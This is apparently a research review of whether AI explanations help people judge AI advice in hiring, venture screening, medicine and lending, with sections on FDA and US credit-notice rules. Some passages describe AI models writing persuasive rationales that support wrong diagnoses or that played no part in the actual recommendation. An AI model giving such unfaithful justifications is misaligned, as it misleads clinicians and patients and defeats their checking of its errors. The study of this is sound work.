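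In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of people and AI working together. Researchers have since cited the result as a warning against equating acceptance with good judgement.

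### Job applicants with scores that were too low

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people notice wrong outputs. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three scores were accurate when compared with ratings by graduate students in organisational psychology, and three were 40% too low.

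Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the researchers also lowered the bars, so that participants could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against him, although his CV listed an above-average grade.

Participants noticed that something was wrong and trusted the algorithm less after seeing scores that were too low. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's score by an average of 14.7 points when it was accurate and 26.9 points when it was too low. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate.

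We would expect the opposite if people had used the charts for checking. The idea that explanations signal competence does not fit the results well either, because participants with charts rated the algorithm as no more competent or trustworthy. They did report more understanding, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 without charts. A feeling of understanding therefore fits the results best, though it should also have drawn people closer to the accurate scores. People were already fairly close to those scores, which may have left them less room to move closer.

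Hunsicker and colleagues also discuss anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. A chart full of negative bars could strengthen that tendency by giving people reasons to believe a low number.

The effect was small, and the presence of a chart accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the wrong scores. Hunsicker and colleagues found the effect in an exploratory analysis after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed, so it needs replication. Only about 40% of participants had experience as recruiters, but adjusting for that experience did not change the main results.

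### Persuasive reasons for rejecting ideas

The competition platform MIT Solve funds ventures that address social problems, and screeners decide which entries go on to the next round. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessing 48 entries to a challenge on global health. The screeners made some decisions without AI, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with both a recommendation and a written justification.

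AI advice made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry, with or without a justification. The justifications made no significant difference when GPT-4 applied objective criteria, which a screener could verify. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion, screeners followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a justification, and experts were swayed as much as other screeners.

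The split between criteria suggests that explanations are most persuasive when they give people the least to check. A screener can look for something that the rules require, so a justification for saying it is missing adds little. But if GPT-4 objects that an idea lacks originality, the screener has no fact to look up and may accept a fluent argument in place of their own judgement.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they were given a justification. Some explanations may therefore have helped people who examined them closely. But the researchers did not assign people to look closely, so those who already doubted the advice may have clicked more.

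Following advice more often makes sense if the advice is good. In a later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the team reports that AI advice, with or without justifications, led to better decisions than screening without AI, but that adding justifications brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a news report on the research, quotes a less favourable finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without justifications. The justifications made screeners reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

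These accounts differ on whether AI advice with a justification is better than no AI, but in all of them it is no better than the recommendation alone. The results also depend on the panel's opinion of which ideas were promising, since nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

### Explanations that disclose a weakness

Explanations can also help people choose better answers. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants compared pairs of AI-generated answers and said which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents that covered the question well. The other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. Participants then saw the same pair with an explanation of each answer's sources, the support for its individual claims, or what it left out.

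Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. Their comments suggest that they often preferred the worse answer because they liked clarity or specific examples and practical suggestions, whether or not the facts were right. Some also ignored sources on questions they considered matters of opinion.

Unlike GPT-4's justifications, these explanations were truthful and made it explicit when an answer had no traceable source or had left something out. Good and bad answers therefore came with visibly different explanations, so participants did not have to find the weaknesses themselves. A hospital could copy this only if its system could detect when its own answers lacked support.

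A larger study should test this result, because only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 60% of the comparisons. Everyone first saw the answers without explanations, so some of the change could have come from reading the answers twice.

*Show me the evidence* describes an experiment in which 208 participants each considered eight claims and decided whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents behind the verdict. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

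| What participants saw besides the documents | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted right or wrong verdicts, or in how much they trusted the AI. Written explanations reduced checking, as the feeling-of-understanding mechanism predicts, but did not lead to the expected rise in acceptance of wrong verdicts. One reason may be that the explanations summarised the documents, so reading one document was often enough. Some participants also said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

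Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how people would have treated written explanations without them. Participants could also open the documents with one click on the same screen. In a hospital or bank, where checking a source can take much longer, people may be more tempted to rely on the summary.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one alternative value. For example, an AI might explain that it would have valued a house €50,000 lower if the living area had been 92 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 88 to 96 square metres, and so describes more of the model's behaviour.

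Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared these two types with feature attribution and no explanation. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses. When participants saw the AI's prediction, those with interval explanations made significantly smaller errors than those with no explanation, but those with the other two types of explanation did not. Later, participants could either estimate each price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all ten facts about the house. When the researchers hid three of them, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and explanations made no difference.

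In the price estimates, the group given interval explanations did better than the group given no explanations, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Röber and colleagues' claim that interval explanations are clearly superior is therefore too strong.

If having any kind of explanation made the AI seem competent, all three types should have led people to use it more, but only intervals did. Better understanding is not an obvious reason either, because the interval group was no better than the others at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. The intervals may have made people feel that they understood the AI better, but Röber and colleagues did not measure this.

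Handing more decisions to the AI was probably sensible on average, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not tell whether people would have stopped using it if it had been less accurate. The experiment also measured something close to adoption, because using the AI was optional, but a session lasted about 25 minutes, too short to show whether anyone would keep using such a system.

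### When explanations lower trust

An explanation should lower trust when it reveals a real weakness in the advice. Participants in the study by Łajewska and Balog were right to move away from answers with no sources, and a fact-checker is right to reject a verdict that contradicts the evidence given for it. A vendor that measured success by average trust would count both as failures.

An explanation can also make people suspicious without helping them find errors. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words had influenced the prediction and could overrule it. They overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, such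 as "research". They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Suspicion of that kind can make decisions worse. If an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, someone who rejects ten more of its recommendations at random will correct about two mistakes and make eight new ones.

The participants who saw gendered words still had good reason to distrust the model, because a model that uses gender to guess someone's profession may treat men and women unfairly even when most of its guesses are right. But the highlighted words did not show which guesses were wrong, and a list of only job-related words would not have proved the model fair, because some of those words may be more common in biographies of one sex.

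## Explanations in medicine

If explanations help anyone check an AI's advice, they should help clinicians, who can compare the AI's reasons with the scan, the patient's history and their own training. Clinicians therefore have a better chance of catching a bad explanation than volunteers estimating the prices of Dutch houses.

### Early trials and reviews

A 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA* tested explanations for an AI that was sometimes badly wrong. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one. A randomly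 chosen group also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The explanations could have helped doctors spot the bias, because they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a coloured patch over a bone is easy to miss, and a doctor who notices it still has to work out that the model is treating weak bones as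 evidence about the lungs or heart.

As of 2024, evidence was mixed on whether explanations raise clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies that had measured this with practising clinicians. Five reported more trust, three reported no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. Some were very weak. One included only two physicians, and another used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust.

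The two studies with varied results, both on prescribing cancer drugs, are the most informative, because they looked at what physicians and pharmacists did with explanations. Many skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or slow to read. Others misunderstood them, or consulted them only to confirm a first judgement. Explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones.

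Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to its effect. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted their doses considerably, but adding a list of the most important features did not shift them further. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

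#### Explaining melanoma in dermatologists' terms

Poor explanations may account for such results, so a team at the German Cancer Research Center built a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists already use. It checks images for recognised signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the signs and outlines them on the image. As with Rudin's bird classifier, the reasons it shows are the ones that determined the answer.

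*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 116 clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI support. Their average accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The 0.9-point gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without, a difference that could also be due to chance. The display showed how certain the system was, but clinicians trusted uncertain predictions as much as confident ones.

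A follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues' *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is less than half an image per person, and 20 of the 76 did worse. They also diagnosed every image first with the AI's prediction alone and then again with the explanation, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

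Few developers test their explanations on clinicians. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three of them measured any effect on people's performance or confidence. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies across medical imaging in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and judged the evidence "methodologically fragile". In several of these studies, explanations based on similar cases or recognised medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their decisions, whereas saliency maps and other attributions more often improved only their opinions.

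### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin disease

A larger experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared four displays and two groups of users, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article.

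The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a nevus, which is a harmless mole. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level, and the AI was right on ten of the 12. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a saliency map, a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and a fourth read a written rationale. An image classifier made the predictions. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can analyse images, wrote the rationales, which supported the classifier's prediction even when it was wrong.

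Without AI, lay people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each display added or took away.

| What lay people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Saliency map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations make people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. The four displays did not differ significantly overall, but when the AI was wrong, the written rationale hurt significantly more than the prediction alone.

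GPT-4V rarely invented features that were not in the image. More often, it described ambiguous features in diagnostic terms. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale given was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a lay reader could see that the mole was lopsided but lacked the experience to know that harmless moles can look like that too.

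Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it would help with a diagnosis. They agreed only moderately, so the ratings are rough. Low-quality explanations did not deter lay people. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated low in quality, the written rationale beat the saliency map by 11.7 points and similar images by 9.2, wider margins than across all explanations. The poor rationales led people to the correct answer in these cases, but people who accept such arguments have no obvious way to reject them when the AI is wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

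#### When a persuasive explanation pays off

Because the AI was right on ten of 12 images, or 83.3%, the benefits outweighed the harm on average:

written rationale: 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 ≈ 7.6 points

prediction alone: 0.833 × 8.6 − 0.167 × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points

These are close to the measured gains of 7.7 and 4.8. A less accurate AI would make errors more often, and each error costs more with the rationale. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the two displays are equally good when

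13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) = 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. Above that, the rationale is better on average, and below it the prediction alone is.

When the AI is 58% accurate, both the prediction alone and the rationale leave people about one point worse off than having no AI. The prediction alone starts to help at an accuracy of about 63%, and the rationale at about 61%. By this calculation, the rationale gives a higher average than the prediction alone for any AI worth consulting.

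The calculation assumes that the effects in the table don't depend on the AI's accuracy, but they may. People who use a poor system for long enough may notice its mistakes and stop following it. With a very good system, they may stop looking for mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Someone who mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma makes an unnecessary appointment, but someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from judgments of harmless moles. A company choosing between the two displays would need to repeat the calculation for melanomas alone, and might reasonably accept lower average accuracy to miss fewer cancers.

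#### How well physicians resisted errors

The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in their top three diagnoses, while the software suggested matching names from a list of 445 diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with the written rationale, by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays.

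Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. That may be true, but accuracy is a poor measure of it in this task. The physicians' accuracy of 11.5% could not fall far, and it would stay the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. The AI made about 2.5 errors per physician. If physicians' own accuracy on those images was typical, they could have abandoned a correct diagnosis at most 44 times in the whole study.

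Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the deferential share was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Even this measure mixes deference with ability, because less skilled people are also more likely to misjudge the few images the AI got wrong when working unaided.

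Physicians resisted the AI less when they saw its answer before giving their own. When the AI's answer came with a written rationale, seeing it first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any display. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, but everyone in the AI-first groups had reconsidered each image with the AI's answer hidden, a step that a busy clinic is unlikely to arrange.

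The rationales' one clear benefit for physicians was that their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with rationales, and it persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who recognizes that she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so better-matched confidence could prevent harm that a test of diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure.

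### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about written explanations. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different type of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale leading to one diagnosis.

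Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step rationale were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Those given a ranked list were right 2.5 points more often than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The rationale group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only an answer. If following the advice in that one extra case saved every radiologist from an error, their accuracy would rise by five percentage points, which is most of the 7.2-point difference.

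Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the rationale as with the bare diagnosis. They also repeated the comparison using only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, and found no significant effect of the rationale. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the rationale, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the ranked list. This second check may be too strict because it removes the cases where the AI's help mattered most, but the first depends on a statistical model of only 20 cases. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, the rationale's advantage over the bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level.

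Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasons help radiologists recognise when GPT-4 is wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | Step-by-step rationale | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

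When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time, whether they saw the rationale or only the diagnosis. They did so far more often with the ranked list. Mistakes in the rationale did not make them less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. The rationale seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists accept correct advice that they might otherwise have rejected. The comparisons between formats are rough, because GPT-4 made only a few mistakes in each format, and on different cases.

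Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked list did badly because a list of five options looks complete. A radiologist who sees five diseases listed may choose among them and forget to consider others.

#### Why the two experiments differ

Xu and colleagues found that a written rationale made lay people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, whereas Spitzer and colleagues found that it made radiologists more likely to accept advice only when it was right. Expertise is an obvious reason for the difference, since the radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and could tell whether the reasoning fitted the scan.

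The studies also generated their explanations differently. GPT-4V had to justify a classifier's prediction, so its explanation supported the wrong diagnosis whenever the classifier was wrong. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 reasoned towards its own diagnosis, and this may have improved both the diagnosis and the explanation. The radiologists could also compare the explanation with a written history, while Xu's participants had only a photograph.

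The results for physicians and radiologists may not really conflict. The physicians did 8.1 points worse with the rationale than with the prediction alone, but the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The radiologists' interval starts at 0.3 points better, so a small benefit in both groups would fit both results. With about 24 radiologists per group, the second experiment had 80% power only for a standardized mean difference of about 0.8, so its significant results may exaggerate the true effect.

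Both experiments used GPT-4-class models, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model will be right more often, so displays that lead people to follow its advice will help more. But it will probably also write more convincing arguments when it is wrong. Neither experiment shows which change matters more, so the figures may not apply to a current hospital system.

### What clinicians ask for and what people use

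In interviews, clinicians ask for something more specific than an explanation. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV service in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. The staff used familiar measures, such as the amount of virus in the blood, to make sense of the prediction. But they said that patients' social circumstances were central to their judgement of risk, and they wanted predictions they could act on. For example, a nurse who learns that a patient is at high risk because of missed visits still has to find out whether the patient needs a bus fare or a different appointment time.

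*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists at a Danish online clinic tried a system that suggests which of four treatments a patient needs. They valued charts of the system's uncertainty and lists of the evidence for and against each suggestion, which resembled their own reasoning. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, provided it flagged any risk of suicide. They also asked for ongoing data on how well it performed. In Lee and See's terms, they wanted trust to rest on performance as well as process.

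Both studies used demonstrations instead of systems in daily use, and neither tested whether the features people requested would improve their decisions. The melanoma study is a reason for caution, because its clinicians received the certainty information that the Danish psychologists valued, yet the clinicians trusted uncertain predictions no less.

Fewer studies examine what happens after a system is introduced. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, found that studies reported on workflow, confidence and acceptance much more often than on patients' health. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in China introduced a model that recommends insulin doses with explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a paper by the model's developers, reports a slight improvement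 in accuracy in a test with eight clinicians, but it was not significant. The hospital introduced the doses and explanations together, so its experience cannot show whether doctors would have used the doses without explanations.

Patients may be adopting AI fastest. DHInsights, a digital health publication, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which one in three people said they use AI for advice about physical or mental health. Chatbots readily give reasons for their answers, but users cannot check whether those reasons are faithful. Easy access and fluent answers seem to have been enough for people to use chatbots without that assurance.

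Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to persuade them it is wrong as well as find the correct one.

### Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

Afroogh and colleagues compare a well-tested black-box AI to paracetamol, and it could also be compared to metformin for diabetes or gastric bypass surgery for obesity. The philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should judge AI as they judge such treatments, by whether it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) sets out his case and the replies to it.

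London argues that careful testing is a better guide than a plausible mechanism, because doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a drug works, and theories that sounded convincing have often turned out to be wrong. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it provides explanations, some patients will get wrong diagnoses that a more accurate system would have avoided.

Critics object that the results of an AI trial are less likely to hold in other hospitals than those of a drug trial. A pill works in much the same way in the next hospital, whereas a change in equipment or lighting can make an image classifier fail. One system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many of the photographs that nurses took in poorly lit Thai clinics. Another objection is that a doctor prescribing lithium knows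 what she based the decision on, even if she doesn't know how lithium works. If her patient is much older than the people in the trials, she can take that into account, but with an opaque model she can't tell whether age affected the output.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor judging whether a system suits her patient needs to know whom the developers trained and tested it on, so that she can see whether her patient resembles them. They think she doesn't need an explanation of the output for this, and add that a sensible-looking explanation doesn't prove that a system will work elsewhere. They oppose letting opaque systems make decisions alone, but accept them as one source of evidence for a doctor. The 34 publications they reviewed were divided on whether medical AI must be explainable, with no trend over time towards either side.

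Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers behind the dermatology experiment, has made a related argument with others. As Chanda, Hauser and colleagues summarise it, testing a system thoroughly, both inside and outside the hospital that developed it, can show that it is reliable without the problems that explanations introduce. Chanda's team agree that testing matters but think doctors also need to see why a system reached its diagnosis before they can have justified trust in it. Their results give this view limited support, because the explanations they tested raised trust much more clearly than accuracy.

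The *JAMA* trial supports Ghassemi's position on individual decisions. The explanations showed the model's bias, but most of the harm remained, whereas a test on patients over 80 could have exposed the bias before any doctor used the model. But somebody has to think of testing that group separately, because overall accuracy may look fine if patients over 80 are a small part of the test. Developers can use explanations to find which groups to examine, which is a better use for them than expecting doctors to interpret a patch of colour when deciding about a patient.

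London's argument also leaves the doctor with a practical problem, because a proven accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the system is wrong about the patient in front of her. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 was more accurate than every group of radiologists it advised, so on average they would have done better by copying it. To be more accurate than GPT-4, they would need a way to recognise its errors, which testing alone doesn't provide.

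### How the FDA treats explanations

Under US law, an explanation can in some cases exempt software from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these rules, which for many products include a review before sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must offer recommendations to a health care professional and be intended to let her independently review the basis for them, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. An explanation can thus spare a developer from having to prove to the FDA that the software is accurate, which is almost the reverse of what London proposes.

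Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exclusion doesn't cover software intended to analyse medical images. Software that makes diagnoses from photographs of moles or from CT scans therefore cannot qualify, however well it explains itself. The meningitis program might qualify if it works from reported laboratory results and doesn't process signals from the laboratory equipment. A chatbot that advises patients cannot qualify, because its recommendations don't go to a professional.

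The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January, according to a reproduced text of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The FDA will now generally not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

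The requirement for a reviewable basis remains. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises developers to give clinicians clear documentation of how their software works, because the FDA is more likely to classify software as a device the more opaque it is. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that the January guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

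The legal condition concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor do, which creates a difficulty with language models. If a model writes a rationale that played no part in producing its recommendation, a doctor who reviews the rationale has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation. The condition also doesn't depend on whether reading the basis helps doctors catch more errors. Physicians in the CORA study often missed errors when a citation looked convincing.

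The FDA has begun to consider generative AI separately. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 responses, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The discussion paper proposes to sort devices by how independently they act and how serious an incorrect output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants the agency to refine it (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). If the FDA adopts this approach, it will have to decide how independent a device is when a doctor formally approves each output but rarely has time to check the reasons for it.

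## Explanations in lending and banking

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the detailed rules under it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes adverse action notices, which give these reasons, as a way to make lending decisions transparent and protect applicants against discrimination.

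### What a refusal notice must contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the rule's text in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets the standard for those reasons. They must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write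 "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

The US rule therefore sets strict requirements for an explanation's faithfulness but few for its usefulness. It doesn't require a counterfactual explanation of the kind the EU's highest court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An applicant can probably guess what "length of residence" means, but if the notice listed "number of accounts", she might not know whether she had too many or too few.

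When a scoring model and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the model and the officer then refuses the loan, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses the loan after a review, the notice must include reasons from both. This is simple when the officer reviews the file independently, but an officer who can see the model's score and explanation may find it hard to say which reasons were her own.

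A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. Those factors don't count as reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may receive two different lists, one explaining the score and one explaining the refusal.

### Turning a score into reasons

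The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 150:

| Factor | Her points | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
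|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 60 | 15 | 85 | 40 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 37 | 22 | 30 | 15 |
| Existing debt | 50 | 55 | 5 | 60 | 10 |

A lender that gives a rejected applicant two reasons would cite length of residence and payment history if it compared her with people who barely passed, but payment history and income if it compared her with all applicants. Both notices would be accurate and lawful, but she might infer from the first that she should stay at her address and from the second that she should earn more. She would not learn from either how to gain the 50 points she needs.

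These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, because in a model that adds up points, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the reference group's average. A lender can therefore extend either of the CFPB's two methods to a complicated model by calculating Shapley values against the same group. The CFPB also accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but its own methods need a separate score for each factor, which a neural network doesn't produce. It is unclear what the results would have to be similar to when a lender uses a neural network, which gives that lender more reason to run the removal test on its notices.

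The list of reasons can also be misleading even when the lender has calculated each input's effect correctly. Suppose debt lowers an applicant's score by 30 points, but the model divides it among six inputs that lower the score by 5 points each. If four unrelated inputs each lower it by 8, a notice that lists four reasons will leave out debt, although debt mattered most. The lender should group related inputs before ranking them.

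Standard forms can also mislead applicants when their ready-made reasons don't match what the model measured. For instance, a model might penalise an applicant for what she bought, while the closest reason on the form is "insufficient income". If the lender ticks that box, she might look for a better-paid job even though her income wasn't the problem.

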